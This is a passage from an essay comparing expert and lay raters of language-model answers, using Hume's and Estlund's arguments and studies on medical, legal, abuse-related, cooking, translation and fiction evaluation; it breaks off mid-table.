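| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as often in authoritative ones. Tone also seems to have misled them about which answers to distrust. Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Those answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims.

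The researchers' figures come from a small sample of 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles. The percentages are consistent with 12 errors in 59 ordinary answers, 14 in 57 authoritative ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones (the other two styles varied the complexity of the language). The differences between styles in the researchers' column could easily be chance, but the gap between the two groups is too large for that. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

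A sceptic could say the experiment has little to do with expertise, because the answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers had no special knowledge of those subjects. They may just have been more careful than the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on it. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers, and they were also instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. If lay raters would find as many errors in half an hour as an expert does, the developer should pay for time instead of credentials. Hosking and colleagues themselves suggest a pool of trained annotators with better incentives.

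But a person has to know what to doubt before looking it up. In the bicarbonate example, a search would have confirmed the dangerous answer's formula and arithmetic. So when an error looks fine to an outsider, extra time can't remove the experts' advantage. A developer could find out how often this happens by giving lay raters as much time as the experts get.

The models in this experiment date from 2023, and newer ones make fewer crude mistakes. The remaining errors are probably harder for lay raters to catch, but they may be harder for experts too. The deep experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) deferred to a model less often than near-experts did, which suggests they were more confident but not necessarily more accurate.

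### Does their knowledge bear on the question?

A kidney specialist's medical knowledge doesn't help in judging a story about a bear, and some people doubt that any knowledge does. On this view, a reader can't be wrong to enjoy a story, because enjoyment isn't a claim about anything outside the reader. Hume presents this argument in *Of the Standard of Taste*, then points out that hardly anyone accepts its consequences. Most readers would find it absurd, for example, to think the minor poet John Ogilby as good as Milton.

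Hume's alternative is that some people are better judges of art than others, and he illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume concludes that a good judge needs this sensitivity, along with good sense, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of people with all five qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* dates the essay to 1757 and cautions that it is only one part of his theory of beauty.

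Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran something like Hume's test on translations. They mixed human translations with the output of leading translation systems from a 2020 competition, and had professional translators and crowdworkers score them all from 0 to 6. The results below cover some of the ten Chinese-to-English translations.

| Translation | Crowdworkers' score | Crowdworkers' rank | Professionals' score | Professionals' rank |
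|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 2 | 4.34 | 1 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 7 | 4.29 | 2 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 | 5 | 4.03 | 3 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 | 1 | 3.98 | 7 |

The crowdworkers' judgments were less odd than their ranking suggests. Only 0.08 points separate their first choice from their seventh, so they barely distinguished the translations. The professionals rated both human translations well above every machine translation. Part of the difference may come from the number of ratings, since three professionals scored each passage but only one crowdworker did.

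Professionals and crowdworkers agreed more closely on translations from English into German, where both ranked the same two human translations first and second. Linguists had paraphrased a third human version as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. However, the competition's original raters for this language pair, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked the paraphrase last, so some experience of translation is apparently not enough to make raters judge as professionals do.

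In a separate exercise, the nearest thing to Hume's key, six other professionals highlighted every error they found and labelled its type and severity. Translations lost 5 points for each major error and 1 for most minor ones. The resulting order was almost identical to the first professionals'. These judgements are easier to check than a bare score because anyone who reads both languages can see whether a highlighted phrase is a mistake. Most of the major errors were errors of accuracy, so the study is better evidence that translators can judge correctness than that they have good taste.

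Even the key proves only that there was iron and leather in the wine, not that anyone else should mind. A drinker who can't taste either loses nothing by thinking the wine excellent. If the target is the drinkers' pleasure, the two experts would be wrong to mark down a barrel that everyone else enjoys. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends, though he thinks delicate taste in art is always worth having.

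Hume also accepts that some differences of taste are nobody's fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume says we won't find a standard for choosing among them. An experienced children's editor might notice that the bear story borrows its ending from a famous picture book, or that its jokes will get tiresome by the third reading. She can claim to judge those things better than the night worker can, but not whether the daughter should prefer a funny bear to a sad one.

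### Does knowing more bring them closer to the target?

People who know more may also differ from the audience in other ways. The philosopher David Estlund raised this problem in Cato Unbound (2006), during an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether well-educated people make better political decisions. Education may improve their judgement, but they may share some other trait that damages it more. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replied that people now know to check for those traits, and that it would be hasty to assume there are no others.

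In physicians, the trait may even come from their expertise. A kidney specialist has read "stage 3" so many times that she may have forgotten how it sounds to someone who has just opened the letter. The knowledge that helps her judge whether the explanation is true also makes her a worse judge of whether it is frightening.

Hume's remedy is for the critic to imagine herself in the audience's place. He says that someone judging a speech to a foreign audience must take account of that audience's interests, opinions and even prejudices. A developer could likewise ask the specialist to read the explanation as the night worker would. This may help, but she would have to guess, as InstructGPT's contractors did, instead of using her medical knowledge.

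A better reply to Estlund is that developers can often measure what political philosophers have to argue about. He claimed only that it would be reasonable to suspect a hidden trait, and lay raters could have hidden traits too. To measure preference, developers can ask users and experts to rate the same answers. To measure correctness, they can use cases where the truth later became known. They can measure interests too, but this takes longer because someone has to find out whether the night worker went for her blood test.

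Freitag and colleagues' results cannot replace such a check, because professionals also supplied the standard. They show that crowdworkers were further from professional translators than other professionals were. Whether crowdworkers were also further from what readers need depends on the readers. In the translations from Chinese, human translators lost more points than machines for leaving things out (0.65 per passage, compared with 0.51) and for adding things that were not in the original (0.11, compared with 0.03). Freitag and colleagues suggest that people sometimes give up accuracy for fluency, which might suit someone reading the news but would not suit a lawyer reading a contract.

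### Should the better judge decide?

Suppose the physicians are the best judges of how bluntly to explain kidney disease. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that this wouldn't by itself entitle them to decide. He calls the assumption that expertise confers authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows more about the operation than her patient, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

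*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) lays out the old argument for rule by experts that Estlund was answering, in steps much like those above. It holds that political questions have true answers, that only a few people know them, and that those few should rule. Some democrats deny that there are true answers, and others deny that so few people know them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead rejects the inference that those who know the answers should rule. A developer can make the same inference without noticing, because training on a panel's judgements seems natural once she has shown that the panel judges well.

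Caplan was not persuaded, and wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also pointed out that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would, and Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006). Developers therefore can't avoid the problem by training on what most users like, because following the majority needs a justification too. If 60% of readers want the gentle explanation and the model gives it to everyone, the other 40% get an explanation that somebody else chose.

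One can also exclude people without putting anyone in charge. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose work Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. A developer could make a similar case for leaving out raters who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one. But this would justify only a minimum standard for annotators, which many people who are not physicians could meet.

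The more serious difficulty is that Estlund was writing about governments. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* argues that knowing better cannot on its own justify coercing people, but a language model doesn't fine or imprison anyone. If the night worker finds the explanation too soft, she can ask for a blunter one or try a different model, so the experts who shape a model's answers have much less power over her than a government does.

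They still don't have her consent in the way a surgeon has a patient's. She probably has no idea that a panel influenced the answer, and Estlund argues that nobody can consent to something without realising it. She also can't ask for a blunter version unless she knows that the model has softened the news, so the people most affected by a panel's choice may be the least likely to object.

Estlund's own solution is a procedure that tends to get things right and that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict people should respect even when it is wrong, partly because trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. A coin toss would also be fair, but nobody would accept its verdict. He doesn't require everyone to accept the procedure, because he thinks objections from vicious or irrational views carry no weight.

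By this test, physicians have a good claim to decide what the model says about a missed tablet, because patients of almost every outlook would accept their authority on doses. They have a weaker claim to decide how much bad news a stranger should hear at once, and would have an even weaker claim to decide what counts as offensive. A developer could strengthen their claim by telling users who was on the panel and what she asked it to judge.

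### What readers would want if they knew the facts

Many people would like a standard that respects readers' wishes but corrects for their mistakes. One candidate is informed preference, meaning what readers would choose if they understood the relevant facts. The night worker may like the gentlest explanation of her diagnosis only because she doesn't know that kidney disease can get worse without symptoms. If she knew, she might want a firmer reminder about the blood test. But she might still want the gentle version, and then that would be her informed preference, whatever the physicians think.

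Hume saw something similar in readers of poetry. He writes that many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. He also says that a florid style often pleases at first and soon becomes tiresome. A developer would therefore get closer to readers' informed preference by asking them again after a second reading than by asking once.

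The obvious way to measure informed preference is to tell people the facts and then ask what they prefer. Hosking and colleagues did roughly this by accident. The crowdworkers who checked responses for errors also gave each one an overall rating, and their ratings followed the errors more closely than those of crowdworkers who had not checked. The two groups also ranked the two highest-scoring models differently. Those who had not checked for errors rated Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B (3.79 to 3.76 out of 5), while those who had checked rated MPT higher (3.77 to 3.66). Falcon's responses had more often misrepresented the request (8%, compared with 3% for MPT) and gone off topic (7%, compared with 2%).

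The checklist showed the second group what to care about, even if it also made them better informed. Hosking and colleagues describe the effect as priming. A reader who has just spent three minutes looking for irrelevant sentences will probably mind them more than she would in ordinary reading. The two groups were also different people, and the differences in score are small enough that chance may have produced the reversal.

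The wording of the facts also matters. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. In their own analysis of harm ratings, when people rated two prompts that meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale 17% of the time. If a change of wording can shift ratings that much, a page of medical background could too.

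An expert will usually write the background briefing. Suppose 40% of readers choose a technical explanation of the diagnosis over a plain one. After reading a briefing by a kidney specialist, 60% choose it, but after one by a patients' group, only 45% do. Both briefings may be true and differ only in what they include. A developer who used only the specialist's would conclude that informed readers want technical explanations, and the briefing would have reintroduced the panel's bias. Using both would at least show her how much the result depends on who wrote the briefing.

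Explanations are meant for people who don't yet understand the subject. A reader who has studied a briefing on kidney disease may find a plain explanation too simple because she has just learned everything in it. The developer could avoid this by giving her the explanation first and the background afterwards, then asking which version she wishes she had seen.

Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference, including that it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, and that it predicts what people do. The developer could check for these signs by asking the night worker again a month later, in different words and without the briefing. By then she may have had her blood test, which would inform her better than any briefing could. But she would also know the result, and if it was good, she might forgive an explanation that had nearly persuaded her not to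 have the test.

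## What happens when experts and ordinary users rate the same answers

A developer can measure how far a panel of physicians differs from patients like the night worker by asking both groups the same question about the same answers. Researchers have more often asked experts whether an answer is correct and lay people whether it is clear or useful. When the two groups then disagree, the cause could be either the difference between the groups or the difference between the questions.

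### Stricter experts, similar rankings

Haduong, Gao and Smith (2024), in *Risks and NLP Design*, asked both groups the same questions about cooking. Three people from culinary training programmes and eight crowdworkers each judged 60 answers to questions from recipe blogs, such as whether almond flour could replace ordinary flour in a cake. A 2022 version of GPT-3 wrote half of the answers each annotator saw and people wrote the other half, but the annotators did not know which were which. The table shows how often each group gave an answer the highest satisfaction rating, 5 out of 5.

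| Author of the answer | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.8% | 94.4% |
| People | 40.0% | 90.3% |

The experts were much harder to satisfy, but both groups gave GPT-3's answers the top rating somewhat more often than people's answers, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between the two sets of answers. The gap between the groups therefore looks like a difference in severity, which cancels out when a developer trains on comparisons but would matter if the developer used the scores to decide whether a model was good enough to release. Only one or two experts judged each answer, so the groups may still differ in how they rank answers.

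The groups also wanted different improvements. When crowdworkers thought a correct answer could be better, they usually wanted more detail, such as a precise temperature (80 to 85% of cases). Experts wanted more detail only about half the time (52 to 55%), perhaps because a trained cook can supply a missing temperature. The ratings are evidence of preference and, for the experts, of correctness. They don't show whether the advice served the reader's interests, because nobody used it to bake the cake.

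*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) found that users and experts judged tone differently. The study tested COACH, a program that answers questions from Dutch cancer patients and survivors about their diaries of sleep, mood and activity. Nineteen users each rated an answer about their own diary. Six information specialists from the cancer website kanker.nl rated a separate sample of 50 answers, with two specialists judging each one. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the tone and length were right.

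Users rated the tone 4.32 on average, while specialists rated it 3.73. The most generous specialist averaged only 4.12. The two groups' ratings for length were closer, at 4.16 and 4.00. About a quarter of the specialists' 79 written remarks criticised the tone or wording. Some found it condescending, too direct or unsympathetic, and several specialists disliked the exclamation marks. But the specialists hardly agreed with one another about tone, so a different six might have given it a noticeably different average. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.15 for tone and 0.60 for whether the advice was correct.

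The specialists wanted the Dutch to be at level B1 and remarked 22 times that it was harder than that, but users who commented on clarity found the answers easy to understand. Ng and colleagues suspect that their users were better educated than the patients the specialists usually help. If so, the specialists may have judged the intended audience's needs better than these 19 users from that audience did. The users were also self-selected, since they used a diary app and volunteered for the study.

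### Thorough answers and readable answers

Experts may reward an answer for information that makes it harder to read. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each answer the same 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians rated all 90 answers for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities. Ten lay people, with an average age of about 25, rated the same answers for how clear the next steps were, how trustworthy the answers sounded and how easy they were to understand. The table gives average scores out of 5.

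| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Clear next steps (lay) | Trustworthiness (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 4.03 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 3.83 | 4.20 |

Lay people ranked the models in the same order as the physicians on clear next steps and trustworthiness, but in the opposite order on ease of understanding. Lay people's scores for trustworthiness differed little between the models, but their scores for clear next steps differed by 0.71, more than the 0.54 between the physicians' highest and lowest scores for accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that lay people saw little difference between the models therefore fits the trustworthiness scores but not the scores for clear next steps.

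The same tension appeared among ChatGPT's answers. Those that physicians rated as more accurate or more complete tended to get lower ease scores from lay raters, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.38, each accounting for about 14% of the variation in ease. Both are barely statistically significant, since the threshold with 30 answers is about 0.36 in size. The researchers calculated 45 such correlations, of which about two would be significant by chance alone, and found no similar pattern for Claude or Gemini. The link between thoroughness and difficulty is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

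Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers easier to understand when physicians rated them as more logically consistent (a correlation of 0.41), so the answers physicians preferred were not always harder to follow. A developer who asked physicians only for an overall score would be mixing logical consistency, which may help lay readers, with qualities that may not. The physicians' scores bear on correctness, while the lay scores mostly reflect preference. Nobody checked whether the lay people had understood the answers or only felt that they had.

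The same conflict can be dangerous for people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions from survivors and put them to four chatbots, including two, Ruth and Aimee, designed for people with abusive partners. Two researchers rated the answers' accuracy, completeness and safety against guidance from support organisations and other authoritative sources. They judged 86% of 268 answers imperfect in at least one respect (the paper's introduction gives 81%). In a separate survey, 114 survivors rated how confident they would be in following an answer and how difficult it would be to follow.

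The chatbot Aimee had the highest share of answers that the researchers considered unsafe (74%), usually because a warning was missing. Survivors gave it the highest average score for confidence (2.35 out of 3) and the lowest for difficulty. Its lead in confidence over GPT-4o and Claude was not statistically significant, so survivors did not clearly prefer Aimee, but they did not rate it lower either.

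Prakash and colleagues also compared the two sets of ratings answer by answer. Survivors were not significantly more confident in answers that the researchers had rated perfect. But there were only 22 such answers, each typically rated by three or four survivors, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers and the survivors each knew things the other group could not easily have judged. In 21 cases a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment. A VPN is easy to install but does nothing about spyware already on the phone, so a survivor could feel fully able to follow this advice and still gain no protection. Another answer suggested that a woman whose ex could see her calls should get her own phone plan. One survivor replied that her spouse pays the bills and would want to know why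 she needed one. The researchers knew that such changes can provoke an abuser, and counted 80 answers that failed to say so.

Adding every missing warning would also make the answers longer. Survivors complained 71 times that an answer was overwhelming, and 41 of these complaints were about Ruth, which begins every answer with a standard preamble. One of Ruth's replies was 692 words long. The researchers' ratings concern correctness and the survivors' interests, while the survivors' ratings are closer to preference. Still, advice that someone is afraid to follow will not serve her interests.

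### Acting on the advice

People can also favour a model's advice over an expert's. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people who did not know the source of legal advice said they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. In another experiment, participants could tell the two apart better than chance, but far from perfectly.

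The lawyers only wrote advice, so the experiments show what lay people favour but not whether lawyers would choose differently. The researchers also set no limits on the length or difficulty of the advice from either source, because limits would have distorted the advice people normally get. Participants may therefore have preferred the model's advice for its style. Willingness to act on advice measures what people prefer more than what serves their interests, since a confident tone can persuade someone to act on a law that the model has invented.

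*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring interests, with a randomised trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

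| Who named at least one relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant, after the conversation | Less than 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with chatbots. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

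The models did worse in conversation partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently to similar descriptions. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words, but one was told she needed emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

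Even when a model named the right condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random. A physician reading the same conversation would probably have recognised the good suggestions, and might have rated the conversation highly because of them.

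The trial did not compare two groups of raters, and the participants were imagining their symptoms. The models it tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But it shows that a model can have sound medical knowledge without helping a lay user. A physician who rates one answer to a complete description of a case cannot notice either problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well participants would do, and their results with simulated patients predicted it only weakly.

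### Fiction before and after fine-tuning

Fiction has few factual errors for experts to find, so it is useful for studying differences in taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and several language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine, without knowing who or what had written them. They chose which was better written and which better captured the author's style. No writer judged their own work.

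In the first round, the models worked from the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's. When there are only two options, one of these odds is the inverse of the other, so dividing them squares the ordinary odds. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine,

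odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The writers' odds ratio for quality in the first round was 0.13. Its square root is 0.36, which makes p about 27%. The writers therefore preferred human excerpts by nearly three to one, though the odds ratio could be misread as eight to one. The table shows the same conversion for all the ratios, along with the agreement within each group, measured by kappa.

| Round and question | Writers choosing the machine | General readers choosing the machine | Kappa, writers | Kappa, general readers |
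|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

If the target is general readers' preference, the writers' bias on quality was 30 percentage points in the first round and 12 in the second. The majority of writers disagreed with the majority of general readers only in the first round. A panel's bias therefore depends on what the model produces, so a developer who changes the model would have to measure the bias again.

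The writers seem to have disliked something typical of machine prose. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, writers were less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram scored as more machine-like, while general readers showed no such aversion. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect on the writers, and three measured features of style together accounted for about 25%, so most of the effect is still unexplained.

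The writers may also have favoured excerpts by people with training similar to their own. But this can't explain the second round, in which they preferred the machine's excerpts to their colleagues'.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (*The Reader is the Metric*, 2025) tried to explain why earlier studies had disagreed about whether machines write better stories than people. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, including critics, students and lay readers. For each annotator, they estimated how much each of 17 features of the text, such as coherence and average sentence length, contributed to that person's preferences. The annotators fell into two groups. The mainly non-expert group gave most weight to readability and richness of language, while the mainly expert group cared more about how the themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how the emotional tone changed.

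Studies that recruit different readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But some non-experts judged stories as most experts did, and some experts judged them as most non-experts did, so a developer who wants a particular kind of reader might do better to choose people by how they judge a few stories than by their degrees. Like Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, this work concerns preference. Also, the features that predict someone's choices are not necessarily the reasons for them.

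### How many lay raters equal one expert

Two of the studies above report enough about rater agreement to roughly check the earlier assumption that one lay rating has nine times the variance of one expert rating. Afolabi and colleagues measured how reliably each panel's average scores distinguished the answers, on a scale where 1 means that none of the variation came from the raters. Reliability was 0.49 for five physicians and 0.50 for ten lay people. One physician was therefore about as reliable as two lay raters combined, not nine, although the two groups rated different qualities.

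For the fiction, kappa can serve as an approximate reliability for a single person's judgement. If r_E is the reliability of one expert and r_L that of one lay reader, the number of lay readers whose average is as reliable as one expert is

[r_E / (1 − r_E)] × [(1 − r_L) / r_L]

For quality, this is (0.41 / 0.59) × (0.92 / 0.08), or about 8, in the first round and 15 in the second. For style, it is 12 in the first round and 3 in the second. Nine is therefore a reasonable figure for fiction but looks too high for medical answers.

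Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the writers $75 for ten judgements of quality, or $7.50 each, and the general readers about $15 an hour. At those rates, eight general readers would be cheaper than one writer only if each took less than four minutes per judgement. Most people need about that long just to read two 450-word excerpts, and the researchers also asked for a written explanation. Writers were therefore probably the cheaper way to get a steady judgement in the first round, but it would have been an estimate of what writers like.

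### Why the two groups differ

Experts sometimes notice errors that lay people miss, as with the VPNs and in Hosking and colleagues' comparison of crowdworkers with researchers. If this were the only reason the two groups' ratings differed, they would agree on answers without errors, and lay raters would change their minds once someone pointed the errors out. A developer could test this with Prakash and colleagues' data, which include each error they found and the correct information. Their own survey could not test it because survivors rated only how confident they would be in following an answer and how difficult it would be.

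Experts also need access to the relevant facts. Ng and colleagues had two developers compare COACH's statements about users' diaries with the diaries, and about a fifth of the statements did not match. Neither the users nor the specialists seem to have noticed. The specialists could not see the diaries, for privacy reasons, so their knowledge of cancer did not help them find these errors. The users could have checked but apparently trusted the program.

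Another cause is that experts misjudge what beginners find hard, which psychologists call the curse of expertise. Practice makes the steps of a task automatic, and an expert who no longer notices a step may forget that a beginner needs it explained. The dietitian may write "30 grams of carbohydrate" without telling the night worker how much rice that is.

The cooking study fits this explanation, since crowdworkers asked for more detail than experts did, but the crowdworkers may simply have liked longer answers. The COACH study points the other way, because the specialists worried more about difficult language than the users did. These specialists explain cancer to patients for a living, and the patients presumably tell them when they don't understand. If so, the curse of knowledge may be weaker in experts who often talk to beginners, and a developer could recruit such experts for a panel.

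Afolabi and colleagues' study provides little evidence about the curse of knowledge because the physicians never judged how easy the answers were to understand. They may have known that the most complete answers were hard to read. To test for the curse, a developer could ask physicians to predict how many readers will understand each answer, then quiz readers on it. A physician who predicts 90% when only 60% pass has overestimated how many readers would understand the answer, regardless of how accurate she thinks it is.

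Professional conventions also cause experts and ordinary users to rate answers differently. A creative writing programme may teach its students to avoid clichés, and a health organisation may have a rule against exclamation marks. Such conventions would lead the two groups to disagree even about answers that contain no errors and that every reader understands. The conventions would also differ between professions, and perhaps between schools within a profession.

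Of the studies here, the fiction experiment comes closest to isolating conventions, because both groups answered the same questions and correctness hardly mattered. But a cliché could be a fault that only well-read people notice. The researchers could have pointed out the clichés to general readers and asked them to choose again. If the readers then switched to the other excerpt, they had probably missed something they cared about. If they kept their first choice, their tastes differ from the writers', and more knowledge will not make the two groups agree.

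### Training on each group's feedback

None of these studies trained one model on experts' ratings and another on lay people's, then tested both with the intended audience. Such experiments are scarce, so researchers mostly infer how a panel's bias affects a finished model from how people rate existing answers.

The second round of the fiction experiment is the nearest substitute, because fine-tuning on an author's books is training on expert demonstrations. General readers chose the machine's excerpt for quality 57% of the time before this training and 70% afterwards, so training on expert writing seems to have brought the model closer to what lay readers wanted. But publishers had already selected and edited those books to sell to readers. The two rounds also used different sets of models and authors, and no model was trained on lay people's writing for comparison. The results also do not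 show how training on the 28 writers' judgements would have changed the model. Their first-round choices would have pushed it away from the excerpts that most general readers preferred.

In a direct test, physicians and people with diabetes would compare pairs of answers to the night worker's questions and choose the one they would rather the patient received. The developer would train a separate reward model on each group's choices, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. She could spend the same amount on each group to see which feedback is better value for money, then repeat the experiment with enough raters in each group to make random error negligible. Any remaining difference would come from what the groups value or know.

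People who had not rated any answers would then use both models without knowing which was which. They would need to hold whole conversations in their own words, since Bean and colleagues found that much of the useful information was lost between the user's first message and final decision. Afterwards the developer could ask which model they preferred, have pharmacists who had not been on the panel check the advice for mistakes, and find out what each person had decided to eat on the next night shift.

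## Whose knowledge and values an expert panel leaves out

A developer who compared physicians' judgements with those of people who have diabetes would still have to decide which physicians to ask. Five who trained together and work in the same private clinic might judge answers differently from five who work in public hospitals in different countries. Representativeness is how closely a panel matches the intended audience in the characteristics and experiences that affect its judgements. These might include having eaten dinner at three in the morning, but probably not eye colour.

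### Three comparisons

The developer can compare the panel's members with the audience or with the rest of their profession, or she can compare the members' judgements with the audience's. These comparisons can give different results. Five hospital dietitians may be typical of their profession but have little in common with an audience of people who work nights. Five dietitians who used to work nights would be more like that audience but less typical of dietitians. A dietitian who has never worked nights may still choose the answers night workers would choose, because she has listened to so many of them.

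When a panel is asked for a safe dose, it matters more that its members resemble their profession, because a few unusual pharmacists could hold an unusual view. A panel asked what an audience prefers has to make the same judgements as that audience, which it may not do even if its members resemble the audience.

Age and sex are easy to match, but matching them may achieve little. Suppose people choose between the technical and plain answers to the night worker's question at the following rates, and that age and sex make no difference within each group.

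| Group | Share who choose the technical answer |
|---|---|
| People without a degree | 30% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 70% |
| Dietitians | 80% |

If graduates choose the technical answer 70% of the time and non-graduates 30%, an audience that is one-quarter graduates and includes no dietitians chooses it 40% of the time (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30). A panel of dietitians with the same ages and the same proportion of women chooses it 80% of the time. Education accounts for 30 points of the gap and professional training for the other 10. Giving some members' votes more weight can correct some unbalanced panels, but it can't help here because everyone on the panel has a degree.

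The traits that matter also depend on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly annotators' traits predicted their ratings in five datasets. The table shows the traits the paper singles out in each dataset, with higher numbers meaning stronger associations.

| What annotators judged | Traits and strength of association |
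|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | Age 2.06, education 1.11 |
| Offensiveness | Age 1.35, occupation 1.08 |
| Politeness of emails | Race 1.43, education 0.84 |
| How doctors speak to patients | Age 2.38, gender 1.54 |
| Safety of a model's responses | Age 0.12, gender 0.11 |

Matching a panel on age and gender would be a good start for judging how doctors speak to patients. But it would miss occupation, which matters for judging offensiveness, and both traits listed for politeness.

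Errors on different answers can also cancel out in a panel's average, as they did with the detailed and brief meal plans, so the developer has to compare judgements answer by answer.

### How credentials narrow a panel

Credentials take years and money to acquire, so they affect which backgrounds a panel includes. Suppose 30% of the audience grew up in poor households, and people from such households are a fifth as likely as others to become physicians. Their share of physicians would be

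(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 8%

A panel of five physicians would then have a 66% chance of including nobody who grew up poor, compared with 17% for five people picked at random from the audience. A physician who did grow up poor now earns a physician's income, and may have forgotten what it's like to choose between test strips and groceries.

Licences are national, so recruiting by licence can also narrow a panel by country. An American panel might tell the night worker to act if her blood sugar falls below 70, but British meters use different units and would show that reading as 3.9. A panel that works only in English can't tell whether an answer in Spanish is clear. When experts recommend their colleagues, a panel can end up with a single school of thought, like the dietitians who were all taught by the same lecturer to insist on fixed mealtimes.

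Developers may not see a problem with leaving out some experts' knowledge if they think expert knowledge is the same everywhere. Díaz and Smith cite Diana Forsythe, who observed and interviewed people building expert systems, an early kind of AI that imitated specialists' decisions. She found that they treated knowledge as a set of universal rules, and connected this view with their habit of consulting only one or a few experts.

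In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), three groups judged answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical language model. One group specialised in health equity, the study of unfair and avoidable health differences between groups of people.

| | Physicians | Health-equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 11 | 9 | 262 |
| Country | US, UK and India | US, UK and India | US |
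| Experience | 6 to 20 years after residency | 4 to 16 years in practice | No professional training in medicine or health equity |
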